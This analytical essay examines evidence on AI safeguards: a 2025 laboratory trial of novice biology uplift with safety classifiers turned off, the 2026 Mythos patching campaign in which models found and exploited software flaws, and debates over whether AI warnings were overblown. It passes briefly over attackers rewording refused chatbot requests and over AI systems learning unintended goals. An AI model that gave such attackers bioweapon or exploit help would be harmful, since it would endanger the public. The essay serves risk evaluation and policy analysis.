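*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the models that the companies first put behind strict safeguards. From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks together modelled the steps for producing a virus, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had only the internet, while the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety classifiers turned off.

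Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The groups did not differ significantly overall or on any single task. The AI group did have a higher success rate at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), and its members tended to get further into each task before they stopped.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results in a statistical model, which estimated that AI would multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI lowered the chance of success. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

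The result surprised specialists and experienced forecasters, who had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others would finish. According to METR, which had a researcher helping to run the trial, the result led several of them to lower their estimates of the risk. Participants who used AI came to think less of it over the eight weeks, while those without it increasingly believed that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single chatbot.

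The trial found no significant difference, but AI may still have made one. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that so few people finished that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The upper limit of 2.62 on the estimated effect is more informative than the lack of significance, because it makes a very large effect unlikely for these people and these models.

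### What safeguards can take credit for

The trial comes close to testing what would have happened if Anthropic had never built its classifiers and had released Opus 4 in May 2025 with nothing to stop a novice from using it for biology. The novices in the trial had the unblocked model, a stocked laboratory that a would-be attacker would have to obtain, and no reason to hide what they were doing. They still finished no more often than people with a search engine.

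This undercuts the claim that safeguards averted attacks up to the middle of 2025, at least attacks by amateurs. Earlier models were generally weaker, so their refusals withheld even less dangerous help. The strict protections also can't explain the absence of attacks in 2023 and 2024, because they didn't exist yet. On this evidence, the danger that safeguards supposedly prevented was mostly absent, so the prevention paradox, which requires successful prevention, doesn't apply.

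Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that the models of the time could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The trial is evidence against this for beginners over eight weeks, but it didn't test trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question. METR says studies of expert teams will be much harder to run. Refusals may have thwarted a few trained people seeking such weapons before 2025 without anyone knowing.

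### What changed in 2026

The trial is weak evidence about later models, partly because of why the novices failed. Many people had blamed a lack of tacit know-how. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, had told reporters that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The reanalysis, by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

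If bad advice was part of the reason the novices struggled, better advice should help them. How much is unclear, because nobody in the reanalysis tested the new advice in a lab. Another trial with 2026 models would measure this, and METR wants a trial about every six months. Four new frontier models came out while the last trial was running.

Written tests are a poor substitute for laboratory trials. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026) lists an earlier trial in which AI made 57 novices about four times as accurate on biology questions. In the laboratory, the estimated improvement with models of much the same generation was 1.4 times. In the paper's own trial, experts judged the work of 527 teams without knowing which had used AI. Uplift stayed below the paper's danger threshold overall, and biology was the area of least concern.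 That is mildly reassuring, but this trial did not test laboratory work either.

Other work from 2026 suggests that capability is rising. In a RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents on specialised biology software. The agents managed the first steps of using it, which could help people who lack the expertise to run it themselves.

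How much this matters depends on how many of an attacker's problems AI can solve. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, describes a project as a series of steps that must all succeed. With seven steps and an even chance at each, fewer than one attempt in 100 succeeds. If AI multiplies the chance at three of the steps by 1.42, the overall chance rises from 0.8% to 2.2%, which supports Olvera's view that an unskilled person who gets help with only some steps will very likely fail. With the same help at all seven steps, it rises to 9%, more than eleven times the original chance. Modest help can therefore greatly improve the odds, but only if it extends to the physical steps. In the laboratory trial, the gains didn't multiply this way. The estimated multiplier for finishing all three core tasks was 1.32, no higher than for a single task.

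### Open-weight models and the continued quiet

Open-weight models allow a comparison, as open image generators did for election fakes. The Knight First Amendment Institute estimates that they trail the best closed models by a few months at most. If so, by early 2026 people could probably get an open model about as capable as those Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted the previous summer, and remove its refusals. No known attack has followed.

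This is evidence against the strongest claim made for company safeguards, that they alone prevented an epidemic, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, for three reasons.

Attacks were already rare. David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that most people "don't want to do terrorism", and the few who do seldom have the training. Those who fear AI most, such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, worry that a model might supply the training to someone who has only the motive. Better advice might have helped the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had the motive but, according to Mouton and colleagues, failed with a biological agent because it did not understand the bacterium.

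A few years without a successful attack are weak evidence about whether AI makes success more likely. In this invented example, 20 people a year make a serious attempt, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without AI. The table gives the chance of no successful attack in three years if AI multiplies each person's chance by various amounts.

| AI multiplies the chance of success by | Chance of three years with no attack |
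|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 94% |
| 1.42 (the trial's estimate for a typical task) | 92% |
| 2.62 (the top of the trial's range) | 85% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 100 | 0.2% |

Three quiet years would all but rule out a hundredfold increase, but they would be only weak evidence against increases within the trial's range. Even with a tenfold increase, which would alarm any government, a quiet period would still be more likely than not. Someone who initially thought "no help" and "tenfold" equally likely should still give the tenfold case a probability of about 37% afterward. The rule of three has the same weakness, because its upper limit would be intolerable for a disaster that could kill millions.

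Attacks also take time. A model that became downloadable at the start of 2026 has been out for less than a year, and a person who began a project then might need several more years to finish it or give up. The strongest closed models of late 2026 have no open equivalent yet, so evidence from open models can't show whether blocking the closed ones was necessary.

The public also has some protection against people who use open-weight models. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse an order whichever model the customer consulted, and in November 2026 the United States imposed new rules on such orders, according to a news roundup by Homeland Security News Wire. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has opened an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, partly to keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon. If attacks continue not to happen, these measures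 may be part of the reason, and AI companies will find it hard to separate their effect from that of their own safeguards.

The $1.9 million laboratory trial provided more evidence about how dangerous the mid-2025 models were than three years without an attack did.

Regular trials would help least with open-weight models. METR's proposal to test every six months depends on a company being able to tighten its safeguards if a trial turns out badly, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

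## The 2026 software patching campaign compared with Y2K

Besides training an AI model to refuse attackers' requests, a company can give defenders the model first so they can fix the flaws it could be used to exploit. Anthropic tried this with software in April 2026, and the patching campaign that followed is the closest AI has come to a repeat of Y2K. Engineers again searched old code for unnoticed mistakes and hurried to fix them before they caused harm.

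Security flaws are mistakes in a program that let an outsider do something its developers never intended, such as crash a computer or take control of it. Developers correct a flaw by issuing a patch, which is revised code that users must install. Exploiting a flaw means using it in an attack. A flaw counts as published once it has a number in a shared international catalogue.

### A head start for defenders

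On 7 April Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and others would have similar models before long. Anthropic therefore gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also offered free use of the model worth up to $100 million.

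One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it. The security researcher Niels Provos checked whether he had made the mistake as a doctoral student and found that he had, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon*. Mythos Preview found the flaw and several dozen other problems in two days, using about $20,000 of computing.

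By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reporting.

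The backlog remained in the autumn. On 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) public tally listed 5,087 flaws of all severities reported to 680 projects and 629 known patches, or about 12%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it. Automated tools eventually made Y2K repairs cheap, whereas in 2026 AI made flaws easy to find, but people still had to confirm most of them, test the patches and persuade users to install them.

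Meanwhile, the number of published flaws rose sharply. According to Epoch AI (2026), well-known organisations published about 1,550 high or critical flaws in June and 2,500 in July, respectively three and five times the monthly record before the Mythos announcement. The security company VulnCheck's count of all flaws published during the year passed 100,000 on 13 November. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) cites another count of 97,664 the next morning, but both figures are about double the 2025 total of 48,150.

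Glasswing may have caused only part of this increase. In February, before anyone outside Anthropic and its partners had heard of Mythos, an international association of security teams forecast about 59,000 flaws for the year, with an upper bound near 118,000, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching in general and only 442 published flaws to Anthropic. However, companies often fix flaws in their own systems without publishing them. A Bloomberg editorial reports that Glasswing found 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, more than everyone published in the first ten months of the year. The public catalogue therefore can't show how many flaws the partners found.

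### The PHP flaws of October

About 70% of the world's websites run on the programming language PHP. In 2026 researchers using OpenAI models found two critical flaws in it that could let an attacker take over a website's server. The faulty code was more than ten years old. Someone had noticed a problem in 2024 but did not think it was important.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, describes how the repair nearly went wrong. PHP's security team planned to publish the patch at 14:00 UTC on 21 October and warned users a day ahead. Dan Lorenc, who helped to test the fixes, had at first heard only that something was coming in PHP, but his team found the flaw that night by asking a frontier model to "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP". Anyone else who heard the rumour could have done the same. The fix became public more than six hours before the planned time, after Lorenc decided to ship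 corrected versions early. Amazon reported that attackers had been trying to exploit PHP since 17 October.

Some sites shut down and waited. The forum 4chan stopped accepting posts, and the Internet Archive went offline for some hours while its staff used Claude to write fixes for old versions of PHP. Hungary took its main government portal offline on 22 October, according to Világgazdaság's *Leállás a magyarországi kormányzati oldalakon* (2026). Its government said it had detected no intrusion. Within hours of the announcement, the internet company Cloudflare detected millions of attempted attacks. This figure indicates attackers' interest, not how many got in.

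Mowshowitz compares the episode to Y2K, which he thinks could also have gone badly without the repairs, though the deadlines are now "rather tighter". A more troubling difference is that the warning itself was dangerous. Attackers can see from a patch which lines of code were wrong, and can learn where to search from even a rumour of one, whereas publicity about two-digit dates did not make computers fail sooner.

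### The outages of November

Between 12 and 17 November, Microsoft's email service failed, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded every flight in the United States, the office-software company Workday went down, and Chase bank, United Airlines and Apple had trouble. The National Security Agency's classified internal network also went offline. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (19 November 2026) reports that all seven organisations denied a hack and that most blamed an upgrade or a fix. On 17 November, news broke of serious flaws in Java, a language that banks and governments rely on. According to TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026), AI had helped to find the flaws, and Oracle issued a critical patch the same day.

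Experts and American officials told CNA (2026) that hurried patching was likely a major factor in the outages, though the causes were still unclear. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that companies' patching sometimes caused "short-term disruption". Yuval Itzchakov of the security firm A Security said that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change parts that everything else depends on. Microsoft patched more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

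This is plausible but rests mostly on the organisations' own accounts, and a company that had been hacked might prefer to blame an upgrade. Some of the outages were deliberate. Világgazdaság reports that the NSA's network had to be switched off to repair a flaw related to those in PHP and Java.

By late November, experts disagreed about whether the flood of patches had peaked. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, had seen signs that it had, while Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, warned that a "vulnerability tsunami" was only months away (Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*).

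### Sceptics and believers

In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Mythos announcement "fear-based marketing". Shapshak (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos breaks the cybersecurity myth*, points out that OpenAI then offered its own security model under similar restrictions. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the dangerous flaws, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details.

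Patrick Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a VulnCheck report published in July, found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws researchers had credited to AI-assisted discovery. Those 14 included only one of 126 published Glasswing flaws. He concluded that people had "overhyped" the capability relative to the evidence, though the risk was not imaginary. In November, Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* argued more hopefully that finding the flaws makes everyone safer because they had been there for years, and that there was little evidence that criminals using AI had achieved widespread success.

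The day after the Mythos announcement, Rich Mogull (2026), chief analyst of the Cloud Security Alliance, answered "Yes!" in *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here* to whether this was a Y2K-level moment. He argues that Y2K went well because governments and companies treated it as a shared problem with a hard deadline and spent accordingly. He credits Glasswing with buying time, but only temporarily, since he expects states to build similar models and some of the capability to reach open-weight ones. His main worry is that organisations won't install the fixes. Even if developers fixed every open-source project tomorrow, tens of thousands of organisations would remain exposed because they patch too slowly or don't know what software they run. tportal's *Preopasan za javnost?*, a Croatian report from the same month, also mentions experts who spoke of an AI version of the Y2K problem.

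The two sides mostly agree that the flaws are real and that defenders currently have an advantage. They disagree more about how much Anthropic's restriction contributed. The PHP case favours the sceptics here, because the researchers used models from OpenAI and Lorenc's team needed only a basic prompt. Anthropic accepts that publicly available models can find many flaws, but says they are worse at finding the subtlest ones and at turning flaws into attacks. Withholding Mythos may therefore have delayed expert attacks more than it delayed the discovery of flaws.

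### What the exploitation rates measure

By November, figures for the share of flaws that attackers use ranged from 0.2% to 6%, largely because they were based on counts of different things.

| Figure | Flaws counted as exploited | Flaws they are compared with |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, 1.4% | 1,363 flaws of any age added to its list of exploited flaws in 2026 | About 100,000 flaws published in 2026 |
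| Google, 0.2% | Flaws that hackers had already exploited | Flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026 |
| Michael Daniel, 5–6% | Flaws that attackers exploited, apparently over many years | Published flaws, apparently over many years |

Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) describes VulnCheck's 1,363 flaws as those the company added to its list this year. Some reports describe them less accurately as part of the 100,000. A flaw that developers published in 2019 and attackers first used in 2026 counts toward the 1,363 but not the 100,000.

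Google's figure, which Bloomberg's editors cite, seems to cover only recent flaws, which attackers have had little time to exploit. In Garrity's data, about 200 flaws published in early 2026 were attacked within 31 days, or roughly 0.6% of those published if the total is calculated from his 1.4% figure. Half of the flaws added to VulnCheck's list in the first half of the year had been published more than 80 days earlier. Some of the flaws Google counted as unexploited will therefore be counted as exploited later.

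Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, gave his figure in AFP's *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026). He called it the historical rate and saw no sign that it was rising, although attackers now exploit flaws within hours or days instead of months. He didn't say how long the flaws had been tracked, but a cumulative rate would be higher than a rate for flaws only a few weeks old.

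The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can also fall while the number they exploit rises. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) reports that VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in 2025. That was about 1.8% of the flaws published that year. By mid-November 2026 the rate had fallen to 1.4%, but the number had risen by more than half. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of attacks, does not calculate this rate, partly because more organisations can now issue catalogue numbers, which inflates the total number of published flaws without affecting how many attackers use.

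Most of the increase came after Garrity wrote that early exploitation was holding steady. He counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, which leaves nearly 870 for the next four and a half months, more than twice the monthly rate. VulnCheck may have become better at spotting attacks, but a critic who still cites the July report should account for the later increase.

If few attacks follow, the reason will not be clear from any of the three figures. If defenders patch a thousand dangerous flaws before attackers reach them, those flaws stay in the denominator as unexploited, just as harmless flaws would. The figures also leave out the number of victims, so the PHP flaws count as only two even though they could have exposed millions of websites.

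### The five tests

The strongest evidence that the danger was real comes from the flaws that were found. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the flaws that Anthropic's models reported by November and confirmed 94% of them. But a confirmed flaw may still be trivial. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a September audit of Anthropic's records, compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. This resembles the Y2K surveys in which most companies found faults but fixed them without much trouble.

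Trials without safeguards gave a much clearer result for software than for biology. Mogull cites a test by Anthropic on part of the Firefox browser, in which an older model produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked for attacks overnight and had working ones by morning. These are the company's own trials, but Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. The July break-in at Hugging Face also suggests that the capability was not limited to tests.

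Engineers who know the mechanism can show that a particular PHP flaw gives an intruder control of a server, or that another flaw is less dangerous than it looks. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel, but after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of them remotely because of defences added over the years. Mogull considers this one of the most encouraging results. However, Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports that AI-found flaws are more likely than others to allow an attacker to run code on someone else's computer.

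Timing is harder to interpret. If the restriction was holding attackers back, exploitation should rise as comparable models spread, and VulnCheck's list did grow faster after June. But each of the tens of thousands of flaws published since then gave attackers a hint, so the patching campaign may have caused part of the rise. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, found that most AI-enabled attacks in the first half of the year added to criminals' existing methods instead of replacing them. A better test would compare the number of flaws exploited after other powerful models came out in the software of Glasswing's partners and in similar software from firms that had no early access.

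The many systems that remain unpatched are the natural comparison group, as Italy was for Y2K. One study cited by Bloomberg found that companies fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that they knew attackers were using in 2025. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites industry reports in which exploiting a flaw was the most common way into breached organisations that year. The typical organisation took 43 days to finish installing patches, up from 32, while attackers needed about seven days to exploit a flaw, down from 63 in 2018. Unpatched systems do come to harm, but these figures describe 2025, before Mythos.

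A 2026 case in France involves the XWEB EVO, a small controller that supermarkets use to run their refrigeration. Its manufacturer stopped issuing patches in March. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the controller, and its decoy machines recorded the first attempted attack 1 hour and 40 minutes later, according to Clubic. Saboteurs disabled the refrigeration in about 700 supermarkets, an attack that France blames on an Iranian military unit, and French investigators found controllers from the same product family among the compromised equipment. VulnCheck says the attackers its decoys detected had no connection with the sabotage, and the report doesn't establish how the saboteurs got in.

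PHP could provide a better comparison. Researchers could scan for websites still running the old version a month after the patch and compare how many of them had been taken over with the number among similar sites that updated on the first day. Sites that update late are probably also careless in other ways, which would exaggerate the benefit of patching. Filters run by companies such as Cloudflare protect some unpatched sites, which would make the benefit look smaller than it is. Even so, researchers would learn more from this comparison than from any of the exploitation rates. If most of the unpatched sites had not been taken over, the sceptics would have a good case that closing public services for the patch was excessive.

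### How AI differs from Y2K

Software patching is the part of AI safety most like Y2K, though the likeness is incomplete. The analogy is weaker for dangers such as engineered viruses or AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended.

As Bryan noted, AI has no date like 1 January 2000, by which everyone had to finish and after which they could judge the result. In *The Coming Hackastrophe*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson forecasts that most software will be cheap to hack for a few years, starting "within a few years". If 2027 passes calmly, he could still be right about 2029. Mogull replies that the release of Mythos started a clock, since defenders have only until attackers get something comparable. Some repairs, such as the one for PHP, also have deadlines. These are reasons to hurry, but there will be no day when everyone can agree that the danger has passed.

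A correct Y2K repair fixed the date problem permanently, except where it relied on windowing rules that expired. A software patch fixes one flaw, and nobody has a complete list of the others. Developers can partly address this by making whole classes of attack harder, as Linux's layers of defence did. Daniel also hopes that developers will use AI to check new software for flaws before they release it, so that safer code replaces old code full of flaws. Neither remedy works for a model that gives biological advice, where refusals and filters reduce the risk without removing its cause. Researchers also have no agreed repair for an AI system that learns the wrong goals.

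Unlike the Y2K date change, attackers search for the programs that engineers missed, and they adapt to defences. They study patches, switch to unprotected targets and reword requests that a chatbot refuses. A quiet month is therefore weaker evidence about the next month than a quiet 1 January 2000 was about 2 January. But attackers' abilities are limited, and Hindustan Times reports that most cyberattacks do not use previously unknown flaws, because older ones work well enough. Defenders adapt too, and Anne Neuberger, a former American cybersecurity official, told CNA that AI is a more "valuable friend" to them than to attackers. That may be true for a large bank, but it is less likely for a hospital with old equipment and no security staff.

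The Y2K fault also stayed the same size while people worked on it, but AI models keep improving. Mozilla's experience suggests code that one model has searched may still hold many flaws a better model can find, so a clean result in April 2026 could be out of date by the autumn. But defenders also get the better models, sometimes earlier, and old code contains a limited number of mistakes. This counterargument may already hold for Linux if Torvalds is right about the peak. It is weaker for biology, because nobody can patch the human body.

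Another difference is who reports on the precautions. Y2K consultants had an interest in alarming their customers, but any customer could test a computer by setting its clock forward. Anthropic decides who may test its restricted models and publishes its own totals. When Garrity checked them in September, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger contained only 202. Anthropic has partly addressed this criticism by employing six outside firms to review findings and by publishing a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the details of each finding in the ledger, so that outsiders can later check that it has not altered them. A hash can prove that Anthropic recorded a flaw on a certain date, but not that the flaw was serious or that anyone would have used it. Figures for refused chatbot requests are checked even less.

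The last difference, that AI precautions can themselves cause damage, is smaller than it appears, because some Y2K repairs caused damage too. The difference in 2026 is that a company that used to test a patch for weeks may now have days. Daniel describes a choice between a 1% chance that a patch breaks something and an attack that could cost $50 million. If the breakage would cost $10 million, patching at once has an expected cost of $100,000, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of the attack by more than 0.2 percentage points. It probably doesn't for most flaws, since attackers never use them, but it almost certainly did for the PHP flaws, which attackers were trying within hours.

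Organisations can therefore limit the damage by rushing fewer patches. In a Microsoft analysis, *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws. In June the American cybersecurity agency dropped its fixed deadlines and told organisations to start with flaws that attackers were already using and with machines exposed to the internet. This is close to the "fix on failure" policy that Quiggin recommended for Y2K, and it has a similar weakness, because waiting for evidence of an attack can mean waiting until someone has been hurt. Of the flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026, 23% were under attack on or before the day they were published.

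OpenAI and Cisco's open-source tool, Shirudo, lets AI agents write a temporary shield that blocks attacks on a flaw while engineers test the permanent patch, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Cisco partner to fight AI bug avalanche*. The companies say it stopped attempts to exploit both the PHP and Java flaws in their own tests.

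## Whether AI safeguards came to look like overreaction

The engineers who patched software in 2026 could point to thousands of repaired flaws, but people who had warned about AI between 2023 and 2025 could point to much less, and critics began to compare them to the boy who cried wolf. If the prevention paradox applies to AI, observers took the absence of harm as proof that there had been no danger (premise 4), and support for safeguards fell as a result (premise 5).

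### The crying-wolf charge

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, moderated a panel at the paper's DealBook Summit in December 2024. He said that safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because people were discounting their predictions as "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Roose was describing other people's reaction. Sarah Guo, an investor on the panel, was unworried because people had once thought that trains and electricity would end the world. She could have made that argument on the day ChatGPT came out, so it didn't depend on the absence of disaster since then.

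Many sceptics argued as Guo did. In June 2023, when the period without the predicted harms had barely begun, the Washington technology think tank ITIF published David Moschella's *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism*. Moschella listed twelve common fears about AI and judged most of them manageable. He wanted governments to apply existing laws first and be patient, because "right now, we would just be guessing".

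In the CSIS essay, James Lewis relies on a list of earlier panics. He counts a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions as a failure, because Covid-19 killed 7 million. That figure includes only the deaths that countries reported. The World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that about 15 million more people than expected had died in the first two years alone. Vaccines and restrictions also kept the number down. Lewis treats a death toll that people worked hard to reduce as evidence that the warning was exaggerated, which is the mistake the prevention paradox describes. He avoids this mistake when he discusses nuclear war, saying that dismantling weapons reduced the risk.

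Techdirt's *2024*, a review of that year's "AI panic", treats the absence of disaster as evidence against proposed safeguards. It lists proposals to ban the open release of models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The Center for AI Safety had suggested a limit of 10²³ arithmetic operations, which would have banned Llama 2, a model Meta released in July 2023. People downloaded Llama 2 and no disaster followed, so the review says such limits were ridiculous at the time and are "more ridiculous now".

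People who had given the warnings seldom replied that safeguards had prevented a disaster. Writing that stresses successful prevention, such as a programmer's forum post *Y2K*, tends to be about the year 2000, which it offers as a model for AI. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* gives the main findings from a journalist's interviews in late 2025 with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Most expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before, but they were no less worried. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the case "isn't about imminence", and people who expect the danger in, say, 2035 can hold that view without claiming that chatbot refusals prevented harm in 2024.

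The two sides were therefore mostly arguing about whether the harms were still coming. The prevention paradox concerns threats that did arrive but that safeguards stopped. AI companies came closest to claiming this had happened, for instance when OpenAI published its count of refused election images.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, expects real danger from AI eventually, but he fears that people who have heard too many premature warnings will ignore the one that matters. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he says that melodrama about artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do whatever people can) draws attention away from cybercrime and fake pornography.

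### Failed predictions and needless precautions

Critics often conclude that a precaution was needless because the prediction behind it failed, but a precaution can be worthwhile even if the prediction was wrong. If a man predicts that his house will burn down this year and it doesn't, his smoke alarm may still have been worth buying.

It is too early to say whether many warnings about AI were wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might be 5 to 20 years away. Three years without a disaster don't contradict him, but they do count against anyone who expected one by 2025.

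On 9 August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made the best-known claim that a prediction about AI had failed. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote in a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He was referring to the prediction that the leading model would improve itself so quickly that it left all others behind. Instead, five American companies kept overtaking each other with models of similar ability. He added that this could change. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) likewise interprets the post as saying that competing models were diffusing power.

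This was a fair point against people who had expected one company to race ahead by then, but it has little bearing on safeguards. A model can help a forger or a hacker without being better than its rivals, so the break-ins of 2026 don't refute Sacks either. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further, calling the idea of imminent AGI "harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Both men wrote after the launch of GPT-5, which had disappointed many users. They were reassured by what looked like slow progress rather than by an absence of attacks, and the models of 2026 soon made that progress look faster.

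Techdirt's criticism is good, but it also confuses the two charges. Techdirt says that everyone who proposed a computation limit was claiming that models above it would bring doom. But a person can support a limit because they think there is a 1% chance of disaster, and no single release would prove them wrong. Llama 2 is still a strong example against the precaution, because the ban would have prevented no known harm and would have deprived researchers and small companies of a useful model.

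In an essay for RealClearWorld, Joe Buccino, a retired US Army colonel, says he thinks predictions of apocalypse are vague and make people feel helpless, but he still supports safeguards. He wants mandatory testing of high-risk AI systems before federal agencies buy them, with outside audits, because "AI can't police itself".

### Public concern from 2021 to 2026

If the absence of the predicted harms had reassured the public, concern about AI should have fallen after 2023. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports six years of American adults' answers to the same question, how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life.

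| Main feeling | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Both equally | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| Excitement | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Concern jumped in the year after ChatGPT came out, when none of the predicted disasters had happened. Changes since 2023 have been only one or two points, small enough to be chance. In another poll, conducted by Quinnipiac in March 2026, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025 (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). Both surveys came before the July break-in at Hugging Face, so it can't explain their results.

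These figures are good evidence against the idea that the public took the absence of the predicted harms as proof of safety. Roose may have been right about people who work in technology or politics, but most Americans did not become less worried.

The figures can't track fears of catastrophe, because both questions were about daily life. Jobs were a large part of the worry. In the same survey, Pew Research Center found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Someone who stopped worrying about engineered viruses in 2024 and began to worry about their salary would have given Pew the same answer each year. To detect that shift, pollsters would have had to ask about specific disasters in the same words every year.

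### California's veto

Premise 5 is mainly about the people who can require or drop safeguards. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take measures against catastrophic harm and set up a state board to oversee them.

Opponents of SB 1047 cited the absence of harm as an argument against it. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, called the harms "entirely theoretical" and said that nobody had used a large general-purpose model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but a law against such attacks is supposed to prevent the first one. The laboratory trial of 2025 suggests that the models of 2024 were little use to amateurs, so NetChoice was probably right about the danger at the time, though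 it could not reliably have inferred this from the absence of attacks.

In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, also told Wiener that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models. She contrasted this with harms that people could already document, such as discrimination and deepfakes. Her other main objection was that the bill told firms to follow official testing guidance that nobody had yet written.

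Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but he did not argue that the absence of a catastrophe made it unnecessary. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) writes that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagrees with people who see no problem to solve. He objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computation, regardless of their use. He thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules based on an empirical study of how AI was developing. Wiener replied that any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd", according to Gizmodo.

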